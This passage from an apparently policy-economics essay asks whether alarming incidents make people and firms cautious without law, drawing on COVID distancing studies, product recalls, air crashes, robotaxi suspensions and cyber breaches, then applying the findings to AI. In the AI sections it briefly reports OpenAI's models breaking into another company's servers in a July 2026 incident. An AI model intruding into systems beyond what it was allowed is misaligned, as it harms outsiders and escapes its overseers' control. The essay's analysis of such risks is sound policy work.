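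In a later update, Goolsbee and Syverson repeated the analysis for two more periods. In the summer of 2020, counties that lifted their orders gained about 7.7% in visits relative to neighbours that kept them. Between October and early January, when several states brought back orders or advisories, the affected counties lost about 8.9%. Ten months into the pandemic, customers were still staying away in response to local deaths. In the summer they reacted mainly to deaths in the previous two weeks, while in the later period the cumulative toll mattered more.

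The phone data don't show how much customers spent on each visit, and the study left out industries such as manufacturing, where visits are a poor measure of activity.

### Young and old in Denmark and Sweden

Bank records fill the first of those gaps. *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending* (Andersen, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) compared spending by about 860,000 Danske Bank customers in Denmark and Sweden. The epidemic began spreading quickly in both countries in late February 2020. On 11 March Denmark announced that it was closing schools and much of the public sector, and a week later it shut malls, hairdressers and restaurant dining rooms. Sweden relied mainly on advice, though it banned large gatherings and limited bars and restaurants to table service.

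By 5 April, Danes had cut their spending by about 29% relative to the level expected without the pandemic, and Swedes had cut theirs by about 25%. The gap of just under 4 percentage points is the estimated effect of the Danish shutdown. Swedish spending dropped at almost exactly the same time as Danish spending, although Sweden had imposed no significant restrictions by then.

The difference between the two countries varied by age. Among people aged 18 to 29, spending fell by about 10 percentage points more in Denmark than in Sweden. Among people aged 70 and over, it fell by about 5 points *less* in Denmark. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old, so young people had the weakest private reason to stay at home, although they could infect others as easily as anyone. The Danish shutdown restrained young people and reduced the spread of the virus. Older Danes therefore felt safer in shops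 and on public transport, and used both more than they would have without the shutdown.

This is a benign example of Philipson's point about partial programmes. Rules that mostly restrained one group made another group less cautious, but the second group relaxed because it was in fact safer.

About two weeks after the Danish shutdown began, weekly deaths in Sweden and Denmark diverged. They climbed to more than 40% above normal in Sweden but levelled off at around 5% above normal in Denmark. Two countries are a small sample, but a 4-point gap in spending coincided with a very large gap in deaths.

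### Why the IMF gave lockdowns a larger share

Caselli, Grigoli and colleagues (2020), in the International Monetary Fund's October *World Economic Outlook*, concluded that lockdowns and voluntary distancing had played a "near comparable" role in the recession. They used Google's data on people's movements in 128 countries. A full lockdown, combining every type of restriction that governments had tried, reduced mobility by about 25% within a week. With restrictions held constant, a doubling of daily cases reduced mobility by about 2%. Cases doubled many times, and ten doublings, from one case a day to about a thousand, imply a fall of roughly a fifth.

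| Study | What it compared | Estimated effect of orders | What it counted as voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goolsbee and Syverson | US businesses under different local rules | 7 of 60 points | Everything except the local order |
| Andersen and colleagues | Danish and Swedish bank customers | 4 of 29 points | Everything that also happened in Sweden |
| Caselli and colleagues | 128 countries over time | About as large as voluntary distancing | Only the response to rising cases |

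Much of the disagreement comes from the last column. Goolsbee and Syverson measured the effect of orders and attributed the rest to people's choices. Caselli and colleagues measured the responses to orders and to cases separately, so both estimates leave out caution that tracked neither orders nor cases. Measured that way, the American figures look less lopsided. If local deaths explain about 30 points of the fall and orders explain 7, more than a third of the fall has no measured cause.

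The studies also measured different amounts of government action. A border comparison measures the added effect of one stay-at-home order when both sides already have other measures in place, such as closed schools. Caselli and colleagues estimated the effect of the whole package and found that each new restriction reduced mobility by less when others were already in force. An order that comes last will therefore appear to have little effect even if the package as a whole has a large one.

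Voluntary precaution also depends on income. Voluntary distancing contributed more than lockdowns in advanced economies and less in low-income countries, where fewer people can work from home or live on savings. The United States, Denmark and Sweden are all rich, but the pattern can also appear between neighbourhoods within a fairly rich country. *Tracking the COVID-19 crisis with high-resolution transaction data* (Carvalho, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) found that people in lower-income areas of Spain moved around more, and that this was associated with more disease. It also found that spending responded strongly to business closures, so the small effects in Scandinavia and the United States are not universal.

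### What the comparisons miss

Government orders can also alert people they don't bind, so the border comparison doesn't show that Americans would have done nearly as much if no government had acted. A resident of Davenport who learned that Illinois had told its people to stay at home had fresh reason to think the danger serious. If that resident then avoided the shops, the comparison would count the decision as voluntary and understate the order's effect, because the order had influenced both sides of the border. Caselli and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own method, noting that official announcements, news of infected celebrities and lockdowns themselves can all prompt voluntary distancing.

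Comparing two sides of a border also misses the effect of anything else that influences both sides equally, such as the US government's declaration of a national emergency on 13 March 2020, which had little formal content but alerted the whole country. Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2020), in *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic*, found that social activity fell by 30% that week, when few places had stay-at-home orders. The timing is good evidence that people didn't need to be compelled, but weaker evidence that they would have pulled back without any signal from the government.

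A more serious difficulty is that shopping and infections can fall by different amounts. Farboodi and colleagues assume that infections depend on infected people's activity multiplied by everyone else's, so if everybody halves their social activity, risky encounters fall by three-quarters. A little extra restraint therefore makes a large difference when an outbreak is close to the point where it stops growing. Suppose each infected person infects 1.1 others. If everyone reduces their activity by a further 10%, encounters fall by 19% and each infected person infects about 0.89 others. After ten rounds of infection, the number of new cases is 2.6 times its starting level without the extra reduction, and less than a third of its starting level with it.

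The IMF's results are consistent with this. A stringent lockdown reduced cumulative infections by about 40% after 30 days, whereas mild lockdowns seemed to have no effect. As restrictions tightened, each further restriction reduced mobility by less and infections by more. Government orders in Denmark added a few percentage points to the fall in spending, but they may have done far more for public health than that share suggests.

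### The gap between private and social interest

Farboodi and colleagues built a model to estimate how far self-interest falls short of the best policy. The people in it enjoy social activity, understand the risk of catching COVID-19 and plan ahead, but do not know whether they are infected. In the self-interested version, they weigh the risk to themselves and ignore the risk that they will infect others. In the best-policy version, a planner weighs both risks. The researchers fitted the model to American data and calculated deaths up to 1 July 2020.

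| Scenario | US deaths by 1 July 2020 |
|---|---|
| Nobody changes their behaviour | 1,925,000 |
| People protect only themselves | 564,000 |
| What actually happened | 129,000 |
| Best policy from 13 March | 5,500 |

In this model, self-interest alone prevents about 70% of the deaths without any law, but it still leaves about a hundred times as many deaths as the best policy. The real toll was far lower than the model predicts for purely self-interested people. The researchers attribute this to altruism and mandatory distancing together, but their figures don't show how much each contributed.

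Most of the gap comes from timing. Self-interested people keep going out until enough others are infected to make it dangerous for them. The best policy reduces social activity by about 40% at once, while hardly anyone is ill, and keeps restrictions in place for a long time. Part of its benefit comes from delaying infections, since a cure might arrive in the meantime. The count on 1 July leaves out later deaths, so it overstates the policy's benefit. Over the whole epidemic, the expected cost per American, including deaths and lost social life, is $12,700 under self-interest and $8,100 under the best policy, which is a large saving but far from a hundredfold difference.

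The model also reproduces Philipson's self-limiting epidemic. After the first peak, each infected person infects about one other. If infections drop, people go out more until the drop stops, and if infections rise, they stay in. Estimates from many real places showed the same pattern, with infections declining only slowly after the peak.

Syverson saw no conflict between this reasoning and his own finding that orders had little effect on shopping. In an article from Chicago Booth, his business school, he argued that there was a sound economic case for restricting contact beyond what people would choose, because they don't take into account much of the harm to others.

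### What carries over to AI

The pandemic partly supports the hopeful view of warning shots. Within weeks, frightened people gave up a large share of their ordinary activity, much of it before anyone ordered them to. Some AI harms could provoke a similar response. If AI agents often deleted their users' files or leaked their data, customers would hear of cases among people like themselves, and many would become more careful or switch to safer products, as shoppers switched to quieter stores during the pandemic. But the evidence from epidemics also suggests that incidents would fall to a rate users found tolerable, after which users would relax and the rate would stay near that level.

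The Danish and Swedish figures suggest that people who face little danger themselves would hold back least. Young adults had little to fear from the virus but could still pass it on. A company whose AI system mainly endangers outsiders is in a similar position, so a warning shot that raises everyone's estimate of the danger may change its behaviour very little.

Catastrophic AI risk lacks the feedback that made voluntary precaution against Covid work as well as it did. In 2020 people could look up deaths in their own county, which rose and fell with the danger. Anyone who had been too relaxed in March could correct the mistake in April. People cannot count deaths from a catastrophe that has not happened. Even a year without further incidents after the attack on Hugging Face would be little evidence of safety, because, as Carlsmith warned, more capable systems may give fewer warnings whether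 or not they are safer.

HIV before 1982 may be the closer comparison. Nobody knew how prevalent the virus was, so people could not take precautions in response. Even after 1982, AIDS cases reflected infections from years earlier, so the visible danger lagged well behind the real one. If the serious flaws in AI systems also spread before they do visible damage, people who wait for damage will start too late. Those who survive a slow response to an epidemic can learn from it and do better in the next wave, but a large enough AI catastrophe might leave no chance to do so.

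Near misses could give the public some of the missing feedback if every developer regularly searched its records for them, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure, and published the count. This count would be a poorer guide than a death count, because it would rise when companies searched harder as well as when models became more dangerous. It would also depend on companies publishing figures that might frighten away customers, whereas county death counts in 2020 did not come from the businesses that stood to lose trade.

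## Product recalls: pressure from buyers and investors

Dangerous products rarely injure the people who design them, but customers, investors and courts can make the company that sold them bear some of the cost. If that cost were large enough, an alarming AI incident would make developers more cautious without any new law. Economists can measure this pressure by studying recalls, in which a firm withdraws or repairs products it has already sold, because the dates are public and anyone can check what happened to sales and share prices afterwards.

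### How a defect costs the firm that made it

A recall has direct costs, such as refunds, repairs and scrapped stock. The firm can lose much more through four other channels.

| Channel | How it hurts the firm | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | Buyers avoid the product | Buyers hear of the defect, know who is responsible and have an alternative |
| Share price | Investors expect lower profits | The losses look lasting, and managers care about the share price |
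| Liability | Injured people sue | Victims can trace the injury to the product, and the firm can pay |
| Damage to similar products | Buyers distrust the firm's other goods, or the whole industry's | Buyers think the products share the flaw |

Liability is the slowest of the four. Garber and Adams (1998), in *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts*, pointed out that a carmaker won't know the legal consequences of a design until decades after choosing it. When a company faces several dozen suits over the same alleged defect, the five or ten that go to trial affect the settlement terms for the rest. But a verdict reduces sales only if buyers hear about it and learn something new from it.

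Shareholders can also sue. Managers may put off a recall because its costs are immediate, while the damage from delay comes later and may fall on their successors. The American Marketing Association's *The Boeing Lesson* (2024) described research finding that recalls became less likely when laws made it harder for shareholders to sue. Some investor pressure on managers therefore comes from the law.

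### Share prices after car recalls

To measure what a recall costs shareholders, economists usually run an event study. They work out how a company's shares normally move with the market, predict what the shares would have done without the news, and subtract:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return),

where *α* and *β* describe the share's usual behaviour. If a share normally matches the market, and it falls by 1% on a day when the market rises by 1%, its abnormal return is −2%.

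*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) applied this method to drug and car recalls. In both industries, shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recall, and competitors' shares fell too. The average car recall cut the company's value by 2.48% over eleven days, according to *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), an undergraduate thesis that compares the main estimates. For a firm worth $10 billion, that is $248 million. Later economists have quoted the loss as seven or even twelve times the direct cost.

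The estimate for cars did not hold up well. Carmakers issue so many recalls that the fall in share price after one can overlap with the fall after another. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly, 1988) reclassified the data and kept only the 29 recalls with no other recall close in time. The average loss shrank to 0.31%, which could easily have been chance, and only one of the 29 had a clear effect. For the same $10 billion firm, the loss would be $31 million.

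Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, found that share prices fell in the two days around a recall, but the fall had almost vanished ten days later. Most of it came from Chrysler, which was close to bankruptcy in the 1970s, and from periods when enforcement was tighter. They also doubted that managers would notice an average effect, since managers see one case at a time. Ford's finance chief, for example, recalled that the company's shares fell on the day a jury acquitted it in a case over the fuel tank of the Pinto, a small car notorious for fires, and rose after it announced a quarterly loss. He concluded that he could learn little from the market's immediate reaction.

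The newer evidence is mixed. Stephan examined 201 recalls from 1980 to 2016, each of at least 250,000 vehicles, and found no average effect, though he left out Chrysler. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* covered 1,460 American recalls across many industries between 1990 and 2014. It found that the recalling firm's shares fell on the announcement and that its rivals' shares briefly rose.

Even the largest estimates do not show whether the penalty is big enough, because they measure it against the cost of the recall rather than the harm from the defect. If repairs cost $10 million and the firm lost seven times that, the $70 million loss would still be too small a deterrent if the defect caused $500 million of injuries.

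Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, accepted the twelvefold figure and still judged the penalty too weak. In his model, buyers can't see how careful a firm is, so they judge it by how long it has gone without a defect. The firm chooses its level of care, *x*, by what a defect would cost it:

*x* = (*v* − *k*) + *c*.

Here *v* is the firm's current value, *k* is its value with no reputation, and *c* is the compensation it must pay customers. A defect wipes out the reputation, so *v* falls to *k* and care drops to *c*, its lowest level, because the firm has no reputation left to protect. Fitting the model to makers of transport equipment, Jovanovic estimated that reputation made up 8.3% of their value and that the market delivered only 26% of the best attainable welfare. His solution was to tax recalls and subsidise production.

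Actual carmakers seem to do better than that after a recall. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert studied 27 carmakers between 1995 and 2011 in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later. But as in the model, firms with good names have more to lose. *The Liability of Good Reputation* found that highly regarded carmakers suffered a larger market penalty after recalls, although the penalty was milder for those with few equally regarded rivals. Very few companies train the most capable AI models, so their penalty may be milder too.

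### The toy recalls of 2007

Buyers reacted much more clearly when American regulators found lead paint in children's toys. Toy recalls rose from 38 in 2006 to 82 in 2007. About half of the 2007 recalls were for lead, which harms children's brains, and 95% involved toys made in China. Parents may notice a choking hazard while a child plays, but they can't detect lead without a test, so buyers depended on the recalls to learn of the danger.

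Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, tracked sales of toys for infants and preschoolers from 2005 to 2007 with data from a large panel of American consumers. Because about half of all toy sales come at Christmas, they compared the last quarter of each year and, in many of their figures, scaled it by sales in the first quarter to allow for toys that were already gaining or losing popularity. On that measure, these were the changes between Christmas 2006 and Christmas 2007:

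| Toys | Change in units sold |
|---|---|
| All infant and preschool toys | −25% |
| Thomas the Tank Engine vehicles made by RC2, which recalled some of them | −58.5% |
| Thomas vehicles made by other firms | −42.9% |
| Dora the Explorer figures and playsets made by Mattel, which recalled some of them | −53% |
| Other kinds of Dora toy made by other firms | More than +40% |

Parents seem to have drawn fairly sensible conclusions. Thomas toys are mostly trains, so a recall of one maker's trains cast doubt on the others. Dora toys range from umbrellas to toy kitchens, so parents who avoided the figures could buy something else with Dora on it. The effect on sales also depended heavily on news coverage. When a recall prompted more than 100 articles in a month, the maker's sales of that type of toy fell by about 35%, while recalls with fewer than ten articles had no detectable effect.

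Manufacturers with no recalls also sold about a quarter fewer toys than in earlier years. Mattel had 12 recalls but lost only 18%, partly because it made many kinds of toy and customers could switch between them. This weakens the incentive to be careful, because safety spending does little to protect a firm that loses as many customers as its careless competitors. An AI incident that frightened customers away from every developer would weaken the incentive in the same way, though it would also give developers a reason to press each other for common standards.

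The size of the general fall is uncertain. It was about 13% without the first-quarter adjustment, and Freedman and colleagues could not determine how much of it the recalls caused. In an October 2007 poll, 45% of American adults said they would avoid toys from China, but toys made elsewhere stayed below 5% of sales and did not gain share. Buyers had few alternatives because almost every toy on sale came from China.

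Investors reacted slowly to the toy recalls of 2007. Shares in toymakers with recalls fell by about 26% between late May and the end of the year, compared with about 8% for toymakers without recalls, but the average recall announcement barely moved the firm's share price. Event studies look at only a few days around each announcement, so they can miss a loss of confidence that builds up over months. The small effects measured for car recalls may therefore understate what a run of recalls costs.

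Congress cut the legal limit for lead in surface paint from 600 parts per million to 90 in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, rather than relying on pressure from buyers alone.

### Air crashes and pollution

Plane crashes are highly visible, and their victims are the airline's own customers. Yet *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found little or no fall in demand for an airline after its crashes before the United States deregulated air travel, and only weak signs of a fall after deregulation. Shareholders did lose money, but very little compared with the harm to society. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, by Moses and Savage, reports that Borenstein and Zimmerman found an average loss in share value of $4.5 million. It compares this with a temporary loss of demand of about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million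 for an average jet airline. Insurance covers most of the direct costs.

A likely reason is that passengers can infer little about the next flight from a crash. Crashes are rare, a single crash may be bad luck, and passengers know that every airline has to meet official safety rules. The toy recalls, by contrast, exposed a practice that was plainly still going on across the industry. An AI incident would frighten customers more if the same flaw turned up in product after product, as in the toy recalls, than if it looked like bad luck.

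Buyers have even less reason to react when the harm falls on somebody else. A factory's pollution, for example, harms people who live nearby, but its customers may live hundreds of miles away. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies caught breaking environmental laws lost market value about equal to their legal penalties, with little sign of an extra loss from customers or business partners.

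In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The harm was more like pollution, which mostly hurts outsiders, than lead paint, which hurts the product's users. If AI follows the pattern that Karpoff and colleagues found, a developer will lose customers much faster over an unreliable product than over one that works well for its users but endangers other people.

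### Why owners ignore free repairs

Once a firm announces a recall, shops can clear their shelves in a day, but products already in people's homes are harder to reach. At a 2017 workshop, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees toys and most household goods, said that about 65% of recalled products were corrected overall, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. Recalled cars are fixed more often, because states register them and dealers can repair them during a service. Even so, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for car safety, estimated in the mid-2010s that about a quarter of recalled vehicles went unrepaired.

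Carmakers have had to repair recalled vehicles free of charge since 1974, so price doesn't explain why owners skip the repair. Some never get the recall notice, especially if they bought the car second-hand, and few people register small products such as toasters. Others have to wait for parts or can't spare the time. Owners may have already thrown away a cheap product, so the 6% figure probably overstates how many dangerous goods remain in use. Owners who have driven a recalled car safely for years may also see little need for the repair, since they use the car every day and nothing goes wrong.

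An owner can also have good reason to ignore a recall even when the repair would benefit society. Suppose a brake defect has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing the driver and the same chance of killing a pedestrian. If a life is worth $10 million, the repair is worth $10 a year to the driver and $20 a year to society. If the car has seven years left, the repair is worth $70 to the driver and $140 to society. A driver who would pay $100 to avoid losing a morning at the garage will skip the repair, although society would gain from it.

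How much an AI recall relies on users depends on how the model is distributed. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for every user at once. Recalling a freely downloadable model is more like recalling a toy that customers already have at home, because the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it.

### Whether firms learn more from recalls they choose

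*The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) examined recalls by carmakers selling in the United States between 1966 and 1999. Voluntary recalls reduced a carmaker's later forced recalls more than forced recalls did. Haunschild and Rhee suggested that managers learn more from recalls they choose to make, because they look for the root of the problem instead of just doing what an order requires. If the same is true of AI, firms might comply with a mandate without understanding much about the underlying problem.

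However, the study counted only forced recalls as later failures, which may make voluntary recalls look more effective than they are. If two carmakers each produce ten defects a year, and one recalls nine voluntarily while the other recalls five, their cars are equally safe. But if the remaining recalls are forced, the study would count one failure for the first carmaker and five for the second. A company that had learned only to volunteer recalls sooner would therefore appear to have learned to build better cars. Kalaignanam and colleagues used a better measure, injuries, but their finding is about the size of recalls, not whether they were voluntary.

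The two kinds of recall also dealt with different problems. According to Marcus and Bromiley, manufacturers started over 84% of car recalls between 1966 and 1982. Those recalls covered about 18,000 vehicles on average, compared with about 90,000 for recalls started by NHTSA. Companies may have volunteered to recall cars for small, simple defects and fought recalls for large ones. Large defects would be harder to learn from regardless of who started the recall.

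Many of the recalls described as voluntary were also not voluntary precautions. The law already obliged carmakers to fix any safety defect they knew about. The Consumer Product Safety Commission listed every toy recall that Freedman and colleagues examined as voluntary because it had not needed to go to court, yet an official there could not think of any manufacturer that had recalled a product before somebody confirmed a violation. Haunschild and Rhee showed, at most, that companies learn more when they act before a regulator forces them to, which doesn't establish that they would have acted with no regulator at all.

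### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are AI products with a safety regulator already in place, and three companies have suspended them after alarming events.

| Company | What officials ordered | What the company added |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Arizona's governor suspended its tests there | It had already stopped tests in every city, and it later returned with stricter rules |
| Cruise, 2023 | California suspended its permits for driverless cars | It stopped driverless cars in other states, and later its supervised cars as well |
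| Waymo, 2026 | California barred its driverless cars from freeways | It stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide |

Uber came closest to acting on alarm alone. In March 2018, one of its test cars, with a safety driver at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber halted road tests in all cities almost immediately, about a week before Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state. When it resumed in Pittsburgh that December, it put two employees in each car and kept to low speeds. It also left on Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which it had previously disabled while its own system was driving. These safeguards were inexpensive, and Uber could have adopted them before the crash.

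Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, waited longer. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise kept its driverless service running until California suspended its permits three weeks later, and paused in other states two days after that. It then recalled the software in 950 cars, which it could do without persuading any owners because it ran the fleet itself. In 2024 Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, but it cited growing competition and the time and money needed, so its exit is poor evidence that firms pull back because of risk.

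Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, also went further than its order. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported that California acted on 11 November, after several cars entered a freeway construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year, but kept its cars on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The recalls count as a response to legal pressure, because a manufacturer has to deal with a safety defect once it knows of one.

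All three companies did more than officials had ordered, which supports the view that an alarming event can make a firm hold back. But each also needed regulators' goodwill to operate, and a company that has just lost permission in one state has good reason to stop operating in other states before those states act too. The people hurt in the Uber and Cruise crashes were pedestrians, so customers had little selfish reason to leave. Most developers of AI models need no permit to release a product, so they would not face the same pressure from regulators after an incident that harmed outsiders.

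The Waymo pause may not have made the roads safer. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure is not specific to freeways, and it is weak evidence about rare failures such as driving into a closed construction zone. If it holds on freeways, passengers who switched to cars with human drivers faced a higher risk of an injury crash.

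## Cybersecurity incidents: when one firm's carelessness harms others

Attackers who break into a company's computers often harm others who had no say in its security. They sell its customers' data, use its connections to reach its suppliers, or shut down a service that other businesses need. Cybersecurity incidents are therefore a test of whether alarm makes firms protect outsiders as well as themselves. The evidence is also unusually direct, because researchers can scan the internet after a scare and count the machines still exposed.

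### Why one firm's protection depends on another's

In 2013 thieves stole data on about 70 million customers of Target, an American retailer, using a password taken from one of its refrigeration contractors. Economists use the term interdependent security for cases like this, where a firm's risk depends on what others do. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, asked whether firms in this position have enough reason to protect themselves. Their first example was airlines, where a bag that one airline fails to check can end up on another's plane.

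Suppose that firms A and B have linked networks. Each year an unprotected firm has a chance *p* of 40% of suffering a direct break-in, and a chance *q* of 30% of passing an intruder on to the other firm. Protection costs $320,000. It stops direct break-ins but not intruders who arrive through the other firm's trusted connection. A firm that suffers a break-in loses *L*, or $1 million, and a second break-in adds nothing. These are A's expected costs for the year:

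| | B is protected | B is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A buys protection | $320,000 | $620,000 |
| A does not | $400,000 | $580,000 |

If B is protected, buying protection reduces A's expected losses by *p* · *L*, or $400,000, which is more than the protection costs. If B is exposed, an intruder may still get in through B, so the saving falls to *p* · *L* · (1 − *q*), or $280,000, which is less than the protection costs. B faces the same choice, so either both firms buy protection or neither does, and neither then gains by changing course alone. They are much better off if both buy it, at a combined cost of $640,000 instead of $1.16 million.

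Here, each firm has more reason to take precautions when the other does, so persuading or compelling one firm can be enough to bring the other along. This differs from an epidemic, where other people's precautions reduce each person's reason to take their own.

An alarm has less effect on firms with careless partners. Suppose A and B had believed that both probabilities were half their true values. When they learn the truth, the value of protection doubles from $200,000 to $400,000 for a firm whose partner is protected, but rises only from $170,000 to $280,000 for a firm whose partner is exposed. Two exposed firms would therefore be alarmed but still unwilling to pay $320,000 for protection.

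Even the larger figure is less than the total value of protection. If B is already protected, A's protection saves A $400,000 and B $300,000 in expected losses. If each break-in also costs the victim's customers $600,000, A's protection saves them $420,000. A would therefore pay at most $400,000 for protection worth $1.12 million in total. Similarly, in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's controls failed and Hugging Face suffered the intrusion.

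### How quickly websites fixed Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 the developers of OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic for much of the web, disclosed a flaw that let anyone read parts of a server's memory. Those parts could include passwords and the secret keys that prove a website's identity. The developers released a fix the same day. The flaw, named Heartbleed, got worldwide publicity.

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanned the internet repeatedly to see who installed the patch. Among the million most popular websites, they estimated that 24–55% of those offering encrypted connections were vulnerable at first. Attackers started trying to exploit the flaw in less than a day. Within two days, site owners had fixed between half and four-fifths of the vulnerable sites, which left 11.5% vulnerable and none of the 100 most popular. Progress nearly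 stopped after about two weeks, and 3.1% were still vulnerable on 4 June.

Owners were much slower to replace their sites' secret keys and certificates (the digital documents that confirm a site's identity). Because someone might already have copied a site's key, security experts told owners to create a new key, get a new certificate and cancel the old certificate. Of the popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after the disclosure, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, although 73% of vulnerable machines received the fix in that time. One in seven of the sites that got a new certificate kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. These figures leave out the quickest owners, who had finished before the scans began. But Dumitraș (2014), a security researcher whose team studied the certificates separately, reported that over 73% of vulnerable certificates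 had no replacement after three weeks.

A thief with a site's key can impersonate the site, which means that much of the harm falls on its visitors. That may be one reason why owners neglected this step. Durumeric and colleagues also suggested that owners couldn't tell whether anyone had stolen their key and decided the work wasn't worth it. Cancelling certificates could also be expensive. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, put the cost of the extra data at about $400,000 a month, but it still cancelled its certificates.

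In an experiment that began three weeks after the disclosure, the researchers wrote to the operators of networks that still had vulnerable machines, contacting a random half of them nine days before the rest. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had started fixing their machines, compared with 26.8% of those not yet contacted. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed, but some had missed a few machines and others did not control the vulnerable ones. A specific message therefore prompted some operators to act when worldwide publicity had not. The random split makes this good evidence, but only about operators who had left machines exposed for three weeks. The experiment also left out devices such as printers and firewalls, which made up 56% of the vulnerable machines and which their owners often could not fix.

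Heartbleed also alarmed companies that could help make the software itself safer. OpenSSL had very little funding, despite its importance. Within three weeks, Google, Microsoft and other large firms had joined a Linux Foundation scheme to pay for work on OpenSSL and similar projects. These firms depended on the software themselves, but its other users benefited too.

### From the Windows patch to WannaCry and NotPetya

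Three years later, Windows users had much more time to act. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows file-sharing. A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published a US National Security Agency tool for exploiting the flaw. On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, the WannaCry attack used that tool to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. The NotPetya attack used the same flaw 46 days after that, on 27 June.

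WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017). Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows for which the fix was available. In March and again in April, the NHS's technology agency had told trusts to install it. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack. None passed, but the agency had no power to make them improve.

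NotPetya showed how little protection a company gets from patching only some of its computers. The malware's makers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Once inside a company, it stole passwords from memory and used them to enter patched machines, so a single neglected computer could bring down carefully maintained ones. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reported a White House estimate of $10 billion in total damage. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and lorry drivers arriving at its terminals found the gates closed.

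NotPetya's victims are a poor sample for judging whether firms learned from WannaCry, because firms that updated every machine in May did not appear in the news in June. Outside scans also measure the repair less well than they did for Heartbleed, because most office computers are behind firewalls. The scans do show that some owners never acted. In May 2019, TechCrunch's *Two years after WannaCry, a million computers remain at risk* reported that up to 1.7 million machines were still exposed to the stolen tools.

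### What customers and investors did after breaches

If customers abandoned careless companies, firms would have a selfish reason to protect other people's data. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, surveyed 2,038 American adults. Among those who had ever received notice of a breach, 11% had stopped dealing with the company responsible for the latest one. Another 23% gave it less business, and 65% said the breach made no difference. More than three-quarters were highly satisfied with how the company had responded.

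Many did protect themselves. About half said they had changed a password or PIN, and 62% of those offered free credit monitoring said they had accepted it, though industry figures suggest far fewer people do. People may misremember what they did, and the survey counts only those who remember getting a notice. Leaving a company is harder than changing a password. People can easily switch shops, but not health insurers or employers, and they have to give a new company the same personal data without knowing much about whether it is any safer.

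Purchase records don't depend on customers' memories. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018), in *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior*, compared customers of one retailer whose data had been stolen with customers whose data had not. The affected customers cut their spending significantly after the announcement. They also moved to the retailer's unbreached sales channels, so the firm kept some of the business that the breached channel lost. Loyal customers reacted less. The comparison would miss any loss of trust that both groups shared, so it may understate the retailer's losses.

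These reactions usually fade. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* found that after a breach at an Indian food-delivery platform, digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash, but that the gap had disappeared three months later. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects. Molitor's *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* reports that after a hospitality company exposed more than 380 million customer records, its revenue fell for about two months and then recovered. Walton College's *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* points out that customers may stay because switching is difficult, so their return doesn't necessarily mean they have forgiven the company. Whatever their reason, a company that keeps its customers has only a weak incentive to be more careful.

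Investors react more when thieves take financial data. Kamiya, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, studied attacks on American companies between 2005 and 2017. When attackers took financial information such as card or social security numbers, the company's shares fell an average of 1.1% over three days, after accounting for movements in the overall market. After other attacks, shares fell 0.2%, which could easily have been chance. For a $10 billion company, a 1.1% fall is a loss of about $110 million.

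Kamiya and colleagues also reported that, in a sample of 75 attacks, shareholders lost $104 billion, about 99% of it beyond the companies' known direct costs. The sample included only attacks after which share prices fell, which exaggerates the average loss. The direct costs of many attacks were also unknown.

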